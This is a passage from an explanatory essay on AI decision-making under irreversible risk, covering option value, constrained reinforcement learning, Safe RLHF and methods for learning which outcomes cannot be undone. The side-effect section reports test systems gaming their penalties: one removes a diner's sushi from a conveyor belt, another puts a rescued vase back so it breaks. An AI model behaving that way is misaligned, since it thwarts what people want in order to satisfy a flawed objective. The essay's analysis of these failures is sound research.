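If no news will arrive, waiting is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and the decision-maker should act now. Uncertainty and irreversibility create quasi-option value only if there is also, as the OECD puts it, an opportunity for learning more. The news must also be reliable enough to change the decision. In the example, a report that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, and waiting is better than acting now only if the report is right more than 70% of the time.

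*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But sometimes people can learn only by acting. A company may not find out how customers react to an automated refund system until it runs one, so it would learn nothing by waiting, though it can still start small. Similarly, an agent that removes one of a thousand suspect folders and waits for complaints risks only that folder.

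Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If waiting carries a probability q of permanently losing 10, it is worth 5 − 16q, which falls below 2 once q exceeds about 0.19. A doctor faces this kind of choice when deciding whether to order another test for a patient with a fast-moving infection.

Waiting loses its value when the act is easy to undo. Suppose acting reveals after one period whether the act succeeded, and the decision-maker can then pay a reversal cost to return to where they started. At p = 0.6, acting at once beats waiting if the reversal cost is less than 2.5. The table gives the best choice at other probabilities of success, with the waiting cost still at 1.

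| Cost of reversing a bad result | Give up if p is below | Wait if p is between | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible (loses 10) | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.09 | never | 0.09 |

### The cost of reversal and the search for evidence

Evidence seldom arrives in one conclusive report. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, model a buyer who is choosing between two products and pays for noisy evidence for as long as they gather it. Product A has a known value μ. Product B is new and is worth either h, which is more than μ, or l, which is less. The buyer keeps updating the probability that B is worth h. The best stopping rule again has two cut-offs. The buyer takes A if the probability falls to the lower one, takes B if it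 rises to the upper one, and keeps gathering evidence in between. After choosing B, the buyer learns about it faster by using it, and can pay a fee to exchange it for A.

Both cut-offs rise with the fee, so the buyer demands more evidence before trying B and gives up on it more readily. In a numerical example with μ = 5, l = 1 and h = 9, the cut-offs coincide when exchange is free, so the buyer chooses immediately, usually B, because a mistake costs almost nothing to correct. The gap between the cut-offs widens as the fee rises. At a fee of 4, exchanging a bad B for A leaves the buyer with 1, the same as keeping B, so the choice is in effect irreversible and the gap is widest.

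The region narrows if evidence costs more or is noisier, or if the buyer discounts the future more heavily. For an irreversible choice, Xu and colleagues prove that the two cut-offs eventually meet at (μ − l) / (h − l). This is the ordinary decision threshold, because wrongly choosing B loses μ − l and wrongly choosing A forgoes h − μ. In this model, the threshold formula is therefore the limiting case in which more evidence is not worth buying.

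### How long to keep looking

A system that waits whenever its estimates are rough might never act. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, give conditions under which this cannot happen. Their controller must travel to one of two rewards. It is given the size of one and has to estimate the size of the other from noisy observations. Delay was often the best policy when the rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting carried little penalty. If observations improved closer to the uncertain reward, the best policy was sometimes to approach it even when the controller's estimate put it below the known reward.

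After j observations, one more can improve the expected reward by at most σ / √(2πj(j + 1)), where σ is the size of the noise. With σ at 0.5, that is 0.14 after the first observation and 0.02 after the eighth. Waiting for each observation subtracts 0.05 from the reward in this example, and no observation after the eighth can be worth the wait. The proof requires that waiting for one observation subtracts more than travelling to the chosen reward does. The maximum number of observations worth waiting for grows roughly in proportion to the noise, so it would be about 800 if σ were 50 and the other numbers were unchanged. A long but finite delay can be justified when the evidence about something very valuable is poor.

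These rules need probabilities, which are hard to supply for rare disasters. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) uses a rule that needs no prior probability. A researcher has an estimate of a policy's effect and can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for a second study. The best rule minimises the largest possible expected regret, including the cost of the study. Under this rule, the researcher adopts the policy when the estimate is far enough above zero, rejects it when the estimate is far enough below, and collects more evidence in between. Minimising the worst expected loss would instead mean never adopting any policy, much as a worst-case rule would make a software agent keep every folder.

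They also calculated the A-value, the break-even price for the second study. They applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each. The median break-even price was about $3,500, and only three programmes merited another study if it cost $500,000, so the existing evidence was good enough to decide on most of them.

When harm is irreversible, the model should weight the two errors unequally. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that if the only choices are to adopt or reject, giving more weight to harmful adoption raises the amount of evidence required to adopt. When Epanomeritakis and Viviano also allow a second study, there is still a middle range of initial results in which the researcher should collect more evidence, but it need not be centred on zero. A third threshold then applies to the combined results of both studies. Unequal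 error weights and option value therefore have different effects, and a designer may need to include both.

The model's main weakness here is that the cost of waiting cannot depend on the policy's true effect, so it omits the benefits that people lose while a good policy is on hold. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, but it would be a serious omission for a patient who needs treatment today.

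### Is irreversibility a separate matter after all?

None of these calculations gives irreversible losses special status. In the worked example, ordinary expected payoffs alone favour waiting, if the planner can choose to wait and bases its later choice on what it has learned. A planner that branches on its future observations already does this.

One version of the buyer's problem makes the point precisely. Xu and colleagues assume that, once the buyer has B, its true quality comes to light at a random moment, at an average rate λ. With a discount rate ρ and an exchange fee R, the problem has the same solution as an irreversible choice in which the bad product is worth

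ρ/(ρ + λ) × l + λ/(ρ + λ) × (μ − R)

instead of l. If the two rates are equal and the fee is 1, the bad product in the numerical example counts as 2.5 instead of 1. The option to reverse the choice has become a change in one payoff.

A system trained on single decisions cannot make this adjustment itself. In the fine-tuning examples that Yamin and colleagues used, a model reads the evidence and the costs, chooses an action, and the example ends. If the stakes are equal and the probability is 0.6, the correct answer is to act, even if conclusive evidence will arrive tomorrow.

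A designer could imitate the value of waiting by exaggerating the loss. The designer would have to enter a loss of 90 instead of 10 to stop a single-decision system from acting below 0.9, as the worked example requires. If waiting cost 2 instead of 1, the right figure would be 40, and if waiting would reveal nothing, it would be the true figure of 10. A fixed penalty therefore cannot reproduce option value in all these cases, because the correct penalty depends on what the system could learn by waiting and at what cost. Irreversibility needs separate attention in this sense, because the size of a loss does not show whether later information could have prevented it.

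### What a policy needs in order to learn to wait

Adding a "wait" action is not enough to teach a system to wait for more information. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could commit to waiting for a set number of steps, for example while soup cooked. In some environments the agents waited for more than half of the task and performed no worse. But they could already see the full state of the environment, including how long the soup had left, and they observed nothing during the wait. They learned when they could safely stop observing, but a cautious system has to learn when to observe more before it acts.

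Training must also include later observations that can change the decision. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) studies this in a stock-ordering task. A cheap supplier stops taking orders before an updated demand forecast arrives, while a more expensive one still takes orders afterwards. Liu, Yang and colleagues proved that if the expected gain from the update is at least as large as the cost of delay, the planner loses nothing by dealing first with the options about to expire and leaving the others open.

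The researchers trained some policies with the updated forecast and others with only the original one. The update raised average returns by 286 for policies that could order from either supplier before it arrived, and by 355 for policies that could not order from the expensive supplier until after it arrived. In the main comparison, the restricted policies earned about 133 more than the unrestricted ones, although the unrestricted policies could have made the same choices. Having the option to wait did not ensure that the algorithm learned to use it well within its training budget.

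Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge for late orders. At a surcharge of 1, always deferring ruled out some of the best early orders, but policies trained under that rule still outperformed those trained without it by about 210. At higher surcharges, the policies trained without the rule did better. Training therefore needs both cases where waiting is better and cases where it is too costly, or the policy may learn to wait even when it shouldn't. The losses were ordinary business costs, so the experiment does not show whether the same training would work when a hasty order could end the business.

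Discounting can remove an agent's incentive to wait for information. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) reduce many timing problems to the rule of waiting while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate. They note that the discount factor makes reinforcement-learning agents impatient by design. In the worked example, the news triples the expected payoff from 2 to 6, ignoring any losses from the delay. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worthwhile only if the news arrives within 109 steps. An agent that takes one step per second would therefore act immediately rather than wait two minutes for a person to reply.

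The training episode also has to last until the consequences of acting too early appear. If it ends when the agent deletes the folder, the agent is penalized for every wait but never experiences the loss that waiting could have prevented. The same applies when the agent gets information by asking a mentor, because asking is penalized immediately and its benefit is avoiding a later loss.

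## Can irreversible harm be a constraint instead of a cost?

Under a constraint, the designer decides how much harm to tolerate, and the system earns as much reward as it can within that limit. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would make up for a disaster, as a penalty requires. A hospital that refuses to put a value on a patient's life may still be able to say that a dosing system must not kill more than one patient in a million.

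The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. It adds a function C(s, a), the harm that action a does in state s, and a limit b. If J_R(π) is the average total reward of a policy and J_C(π) is its average total harm, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

For an irreversible outcome, a designer can assign 1 unit of harm when the system enters a trap and none at any other time. A run can enter the trap only once, so the average total harm is the probability of disaster, and b = 0.01 limits that probability to 1%. This works only if harm is not discounted. Many versions of the model discount harm in the same way as reward, and at γ = 0.99 a policy that is certain to cause a disaster at step 460 would satisfy the constraint, because the discounted harm is less than 0.01.

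### How the algorithm finds a price

Many algorithms for this problem use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty. They attach a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of harm and train an ordinary learner on the reward R(s, a) − λC(s, a). They then run the resulting policy, measure its average harm and update the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − b))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price goes up if the policy did more harm than the limit allows and comes down if it did less. The algorithm then trains on the new price and repeats the cycle. As *CSPO* (2026) points out, the price accumulates past violations, so a policy that keeps exceeding the limit faces an ever larger penalty.

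Suppose a risky policy earns 10 per run and ends in disaster with probability 0.1, while a safe policy earns 4 and never ends in disaster. With a penalty of λ per disaster, the risky policy is worth 10 − 0.1λ, so the two policies tie when λ is 60. If the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.01 and η = 100, each round with the risky policy raises the penalty by 9, and each round with the safe policy lowers it by 1. The penalty starts at zero, and the system chooses the safe policy when the two tie.

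| Round | Price | Policy chosen | Chance of disaster | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0 to 54 | Risky | 0.1 | +9 each |
| 8 to 11 | 63 to 60 | Safe | 0 | −1 each |
| 12 | 59 | Risky | 0.1 | +9 |
| 13 to 21 | 68 to 60 | Safe | 0 | −1 each |
| 22 | 59 | Risky | 0.1 | +9 |

From round 12 on, the algorithm uses the risky policy once every ten rounds. The average reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the average chance of disaster is 0.01. No other mixture of the two policies gives a higher average reward within the limit.

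In this sense a constraint is a penalty whose size the algorithm finds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that with unlimited data the method converges on the best permitted policy, because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, so the best value under the limit equals the best value under the right penalty. The hospital's limit therefore implies how much reward a life is worth, even if nobody calculates it. In the example, relaxing the limit from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise the reward from 4.6 to 5.2, which is 60 per disaster.

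A fixed penalty of 60 would still not enforce the constraint. At exactly 60 the policies tie, so the penalty gives no reason to use the risky one in only a tenth of runs rather than in all of them. If the risky policy later earns 20, a fixed penalty of 60 favours it in every run, which leads to disasters at ten times the permitted rate. Under the constraint, the penalty rises to 160 and the risky policy is still used in one run in ten.

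The constraint also has a weakness. If the risky policy earns only 4.1, the algorithm's penalty for disaster falls to 1 and it still uses the risky policy in one run in ten, accepting a 0.01 chance of disaster for an extra 0.01 of reward. A fixed penalty of 60 would rule that out. A designer can protect against both problems by combining a limit with a minimum penalty.

### What a limit on the average permits

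A limit of 0.01 on the probability of disaster permits about 100 disasters over 10,000 runs. It also doesn't control how the risk is distributed among them. In the mixture, nine runs in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries ten times the limit, which would be hard to defend if each run treated a different patient.

This happens in trained systems too. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a double pendulum in a simulation without random disturbances. Two standard constrained algorithms met the limit on average by concentrating on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a single penalty multiplier causes part of this problem because it pools the harm from every state. A neural network can learn a separate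 multiplier for each state, but the multipliers and the policy then oscillate even more than usual.

Those swings matter because the guarantee often applies to the average of all policies from training, while developers deploy the last one. In the example, a developer who stops after round 22 deploys the risky policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update under which the last policy itself converges.

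### Limits on whole runs

A chance constraint sets the probability that a run stays safe from start to finish:

Pr(s₀, s₁, …, s_N are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ

For a trap, this is the same as the limit in the example, with δ = 0.01. It is stricter than applying the same limit to each step, because small risks accumulate over a long run.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual version of this constraint can encourage failure. In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target with probability 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. A robot that stays near its starting point uses hardly any energy, so under the permitted policy with the lowest energy use, the robot sometimes gave up at once and otherwise took a long, careful route. Its average energy use on successful trips was 21.8.

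The researchers argue that the objective should leave out the energy use of a crashed robot because it is irrelevant. But if a crash simply cancelled this cost, the planner would gain by crashing the robot whenever a trip used a lot of energy. To remove that incentive, they also leave out any successful trip that costs more than its success is worth at the current price, and don't count it towards the required 60%. Under this objective, successful trips cost 19.7, and the robot failed only when it took a risk to save energy.

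In another layout, the robot could take a shortcut through a narrow gap or go the long way round. Schmid and colleagues varied the penalty for failure by hand to see its effect.

| Price of failure | Trips that failed | Average cost of a successful trip |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 54% | 12.4 |
| 16 | 53% | 12.6 |
| 18 | 36% | 14.6 |
| 20 | 4% | 17.0 |

A designer who guessed a penalty of 16 instead of 20 would get a robot that fails more than half the time, which is a good reason to specify the acceptable probability of failure and let an algorithm find the penalty. The planner repeatedly halves the range of possible penalties, then mixes the policies from either side of the answer.

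### Limits on the worst cases

Some harms vary in size, and an average can then hide a rare large one. A limit on tail risk applies to the average of the worst outcomes only. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)] ≤ c

Here X is the total harm in a run and F⁻¹(1 − α) is the level that only the worst fraction α of runs reach. With α = 0.05, the constraint limits the average harm in the worst 5% of runs.

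*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a small maze with a harm limit of 5. A long path always causes 4 units of harm. A short path usually causes 2, but causes 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of runs. The short path averages 4.7, so it meets the limit if the limit applies to average harm, but not if it applies to the worst 5% of runs, which all cause 20.

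A learner with a limit on average harm chose the short path in all ten training runs, as it should have. WCSAC, an established algorithm that limits tail risk, found the long path in only 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. In the failures that McCarthy and colleagues examined, it took neither path, apparently because it had overestimated the harm on the long one and avoided the experience that would have corrected the estimate. Their own algorithm, ORAC, which explores using optimistic estimates of both reward and harm, found the long path in 100% of runs in the first test and 80% in the second. A correct constraint is evidently not enough if caution stops the learner from discovering the safe option.

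On harder tasks the tail limit helped, but the loss in performance varied. In a simulated navigation task with a harm limit of 10, the learner with a constraint on average harm averaged 15.5 units, exceeding its own limit. ORAC, set to limit harm in the worst half of runs, averaged 4.9 overall and 8.9 in that half, and gave up less than 3% of the reward. In a task with moving obstacles, both tail-risk algorithms slightly exceeded the limit when it applied to the worst quarter of runs. In a building that had to stay at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts, ORAC met the limit in the worst 5% of months and the average-constrained learner did not, but ORAC's penalty for electricity demand was more than twice that learner's.

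CVaR_α is still an average, though only over the worst runs. If the guard appeared in fewer than about one run in 120, the short path would satisfy the limit of 5 on the worst 5% of runs. And when the loss is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, limiting CVaR_α to c is the same as limiting the disaster's probability to αc, which a designer could do directly. CVaR_α is most useful when a system can cause both small and large losses.

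### Budgets that the system can see

A limit on the average cannot guide a system in the middle of a run, because the system doesn't know how much harm it has already done. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) added the remaining damage allowance to the state, and Sauté RL applied the same idea to modern learning algorithms. The budget z starts at d, and after each step

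z_{t+1} = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ

where l is the harm done in that step and γ is the discount factor for harm. Sootla and colleagues set this to 1 in their experiments, so the budget simply shrank by the amount of harm. Once z falls below zero, the learner pays a large cost n at every step. As n grows without limit, the optimal policy keeps every run within budget with probability one, provided that some policy can.

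On a pendulum swing-up task, three learning algorithms with a visible budget stayed within it in every test run. Their Lagrangian versions, which limited the average across runs, all had some runs that exceeded the budget. In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs with the visible budget also exceeded it. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 brought some back, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. When they hid the budget but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum controller became too cautious and left much of its budget unused.

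A budget suits harm that builds up, such as wear on a bearing or a dose of radiation, because the system can become more careful as the budget runs down. But a single fatal error uses up the whole budget at once, so the system can't use the remaining budget to tell when to be more careful.

### Safety before reward

Strict priority puts the Safety First axiom into practice, with reward used only to break ties:

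first find p* = max Pr(safe), then maximise J_R(π) subject to Pr(safe) = p*

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid and four time steps. From one square, the best policy gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right. This ordering has the same drawback as an infinite cost.

A tolerance makes it more practical. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier work by Wray and colleagues in which the system may accept a specified loss in a higher-priority goal to do better on a lower one. If the system may fall short of p* by 0.01, it can again choose the mixture worth 4.6. Unlike an ordinary constraint, this one can always be met, because the designer sets it relative to the safest available policy.

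The difference shows if the safe policy in the example carries a small risk of its own.

| Requirement | Best reward if the safe policy has no risk | Best reward if its risk is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster at most 0.01 | 4.60 | 4.55 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of runs at most 0.01 | 4.03 | No policy qualifies |
| No disaster, with probability one | 4.00 | No policy qualifies |
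| Safety first, then reward | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Few real systems can reduce the risk of irreversible harm to exactly zero, so a designer who requires zero risk may get no policy at all, or one that meets the requirement only in a simulator.

Training a system for safety first can also make it too cautious. Schmid and colleagues trained a version of their robot to succeed as often as possible, then lowered the penalty for failure until it succeeded about 60% of the time. In the layout with the gap, this robot never learned to use the shortcut, and its successful trips had a cost of 16.30, compared with 14.31 for the planner that was given the environment's rules. Schmid and colleagues suspect that starting from the safest policy kept the robot from finding a better balance.

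### Violations that shorten the future

In February 2026, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating every violation as a chance that the run has ended. If a step breaks a limit by an amount c, the probability of continuing is

p = exp(−k × c)

where k sets the strictness. The learner multiplies both the step's reward and its discount factor by p. With k at 0.2, a violation of size 1 makes p about 0.82, so the learner loses 18% of the reward from that step and from every later one. If p is zero, it loses everything that would have followed, even if the simulator carries on or resets. The constraint is that the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen step must be at least ρ.

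With this method, the Lagrange multiplier becomes a fixed bonus for every step survived. In the first section, policy A, which has a small chance of stopping, narrowly beat the risk-free policy B at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.2 per step makes A worth about 109 and B worth 110, so training now selects B. The bonus partly offsets the low weight that discounting gives to the future.

Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated human bodies to walk within limits on speed, joint strain, muscle use and the force of each footstep. They compared their method with a specialised one that adjusts its penalties during training. On each of three bodies, the two methods' best scores for resemblance to real human walking differed by less than two percentage points. On the most complex body, which has 90 muscles, the new method reached its best score after 21 million training steps and the older one after 90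 million.

The approach did less well when the task set a limit on total harm. In a navigation task with a limit of 25, neither algorithm met the limit after a million steps. After three million, one did, averaging 23.3, though the result varied widely between training runs. In a driving task with buttons to press, the algorithm the researchers examined most closely either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward. They prove that average total harm can grow without bound while this measure of survival stays the same, because further harm barely reduces the weight of a run that has already lost nearly all of it.

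The method also assumes that rewards are never negative. If each step has a negative net reward, a system can do better by shortening its future, much as Chen's planner gambled in declining environments. The method lowers the value of actions that violate the constraint but does not forbid them, so Milosevic and colleagues recommend a different mechanism, such as a filter on actions, when even one violation is unacceptable.

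### The cost of zero violation

Learners have to estimate harm from experience, and their estimates are never exact. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much experience they need. Their environment has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and both the reward and the harm in each step lie between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the best permitted reward while exceeding the limit by no more than ε, a learner needs roughly

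SAH³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is no more than it would need without a constraint. To get as close to the best reward without exceeding the limit at all, it needs roughly

SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

The slack, ζ, is how far below the limit b the safest policy can bring harm. A learner that must not exceed b has to aim for a stricter limit, b − Δ, to leave room for its own errors. It can reduce harm by Δ by using the safest policy for a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. Each of those episodes may lose up to H in reward, so the margin can reduce average reward by up to HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss to at most ε/2, Δ can be no larger than ζε/(2H). The learner must therefore estimate harm to within about ζε/H instead of ε. The number of episodes it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so that number rises by a factor of (H/ζ)².

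In the mixture example the slack is 0.01, because the limit is 0.01 and the safe policy has no risk. If that policy had a risk of 0.009, the slack would be 0.001 and the bound would be a hundred times larger. Harm is never negative, so the slack can't exceed the limit. Tightening the limit from one in a hundred to one in a million therefore raises the bound by a factor of about 100 million or more. The bound matches a known lower limit on what any algorithm can achieve across all such environments, although a particular environment may be much easier. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/ζ² dependence when the limit applies to harm per step over the long run.

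"Zero violation" means that, with high probability, the final policy's average harm is within the limit. If the limit is one disaster per hundred runs, a policy with zero violation may still cause one per hundred on average.

### Disasters during training

The Lagrangian method detects that a policy is too harmful by running it. If the algorithm in the example used 1,000 runs per round to measure harm, it would cause about 700 disasters in the first seven rounds, before the penalty rose above 60. After that, it would cause about 100 every ten rounds. In a simulator, this uses only computing time.

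A theoretical guarantee can conceal such a start. Liu, Li and Yang measure violations over K training episodes as

max(0, Σ (J_C(π_k) − b))

which lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. The first seven rounds of the example exceed the limit by a total of 0.63, and 63 rounds with the safe policy bring the sum back to zero. That accounting suits a factory's annual emissions, but it makes no sense for deaths. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a stricter measure that adds up only the violations, so later caution can't erase them. Its bound also depends on slack.

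Most of the stricter constraints described above apply only to the finished policy. Sootla et al. and McCarthy et al. both say that their methods do not ensure safety during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduced the number of violations by changing the starting budget as training progressed. *LexiSafe* (2026) combines strict priority with offline learning, in which the system trains on recorded experience without acting. This avoids new disasters during training, but somebody must already have recorded what leads to them.

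### Constraints on language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained optimisation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators rank responses on each separately, and mark a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then used the Lagrangian method to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful.

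The researchers originally wanted every response to have a harm score of zero or less. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. Averaging loosens the constraint more here than in the usual formulation because harmless responses get negative scores. One response with a score of +9 and nine with scores of −1 average to zero, so a model can give a dangerous answer and still meet the limit if its other answers score low enough.

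Several later methods try to make the constraint more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a condition that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as open-ended and proves that its algorithms converge. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the model's weights and instead applies the trade-off while the model generates a response.

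*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average harm with a comparison between the new model's whole distribution of harm and the original model's. Ideally, the new model would be less likely than the original to exceed any given level of harm. In tests, models trained this way were about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on a set of harmful requests unlike the training data. But the training condition adds up the improvements at each level of the distribution and ignores any deterioration, so a model could satisfy it by making its ordinary responses less harmful while its worst ones became more harmful. The method lets developers reduce this danger by giving more weight to the worst responses.

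*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses safety during training, before the model is deployed. Some RLHF algorithms collect feedback by running slightly altered copies of the model, and those copies may break the limit on harm even when the main model doesn't. The paper proves that, with high probability, its algorithm keeps every model it runs during training, including the altered copies, within all the constraints. But each constraint limits only average harm, so a training run that meets them all can still produce a response that does irreversible damage.

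## Can a system learn which outcomes cannot be undone?

A penalty, a limit or a reason to wait is useless unless the system can distinguish irreversible outcomes from ordinary setbacks. Designers can seldom list every irreversible outcome in advance, so some researchers have tried to train systems to recognise such outcomes from experience. Software agents have few enough tools to describe one by one, so other researchers have recorded by hand which tools' actions can be undone.

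### Keeping a way back

Most proofs about learning assume an environment without traps. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require that a system recalled at a random moment be able to return to its home state with at least a set probability. Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

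They also showed why some simpler definitions fail. Requiring only that a way back exists is not enough, because the system may be unable to identify it. Averaging over uncertainty is also unsafe. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually, but the real robot has a 50% chance of being locked in forever.

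In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to put everything back afterwards. Before the first policy takes an action, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability of recovery. When the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over instead. In a simulated task where a robot arm could knock a puck out of reach, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated runner near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward.

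A failed reset may only mean that the reset policy is still unskilled. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore use a manual reset only after a set number of failed attempts. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead trains a separate classifier to predict whether the current state is irreversible.

### Penalties for lost possibilities

A rule that the system must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid it from making an omelette, because broken eggs can't be restored. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty instead, so the system can break eggs if the reward is large enough, but a slightly shorter walk doesn't justify breaking a vase.

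The simplest such penalty is 1 if the system can no longer return to a comparison state, called the baseline, and 0 if it can. But then breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and R(x, s) measures how easily the system can get from x to s, from 0 for impossible to 1. A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. Breaking one vase leaves four of them reachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two gives 3/4 and breaking all three gives 7/8. The penalty now grows with the damage, though in a room with more vases, breaking the tenth would add only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, which would require someone to supply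 those values.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other people want. In one test, a system with this baseline took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing from the start, the system may undo its own work. One system earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the rescue.

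The version that avoided both problems compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and follows both choices into the future to catch delayed effects. It still depends on inaction being harmless. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the driver's coffee anyway, so the system gets no penalty for spilling it. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

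### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a signal that is easier to obtain. In recordings of a system at work, a vase is often intact first and broken later, but never the other way round. They trained a classifier to predict which of two moments from the same recording came first. If it predicts the order with high confidence, the change between them is probably hard to reverse.

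More precisely, for an action a in state s, let φ̄ be the estimated probability that s comes after the state that a leads to, when both appear in a recording. Let φ be the probability that the current policy returns to s after taking a. They proved that

φ̄ ≥ φ / 2

so a value of φ̄ close to zero shows that the policy rarely gets back. It does not show that no policy could. A system that always visits the kitchen before the garden will produce recordings in which the walk between them looks irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using policies that keep changing and act partly at random.

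The reversibility estimate served as a penalty and as a filter that rejects irreversible actions. The penalty helped a standard algorithm solve all 1,000 levels of a test set of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly placed box can make a level impossible. In another test, the filter learned from recordings of a system acting at random, then blocked irreversible actions by a new learner that had to cross a garden. The new learner reached its goal without trampling any grass during training, but it learned more slowly, and the random system had trampled grass while the recordings were made.

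### A planner that can represent a fall

Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner that learns about irreversible outcomes from recorded camera images. It uses an existing world model that compresses each image into an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts the next embedding after a short block of actions. The original planner tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the embedding of a goal image.

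Crossing the ice takes 10 or 50 steps with even odds, or 30 on average, and the detour takes 20. To see why the world model predicts neither a crossing nor a fall, label a safe crossing 0 and a fall 1. A prediction of x has an average squared error of

0.5x² + 0.5(1 − x)²

which is lowest at x = 0.5, an outcome that never happens.

Better planning cannot recover the missing information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this with a second environment, where crossing is always safe but leads to a state that matches the first environment's average. A planner that knows only the average prediction must behave the same way in both. In the ice example, crossing wastes 10 steps on average if the ice can break, and taking the detour wastes 10 steps if it cannot. The researchers also let a planner that predicts only one future search at least 20 times as many candidate plans. Its success rate rose by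 10 percentage points on the ice task and hardly changed on three others.

Their own planner keeps the world model and adds a small network that turns each prediction into eight possible futures. They train this network to minimise the energy score:

E|ŷ − y| − ½E|ŷ − ŷ′|

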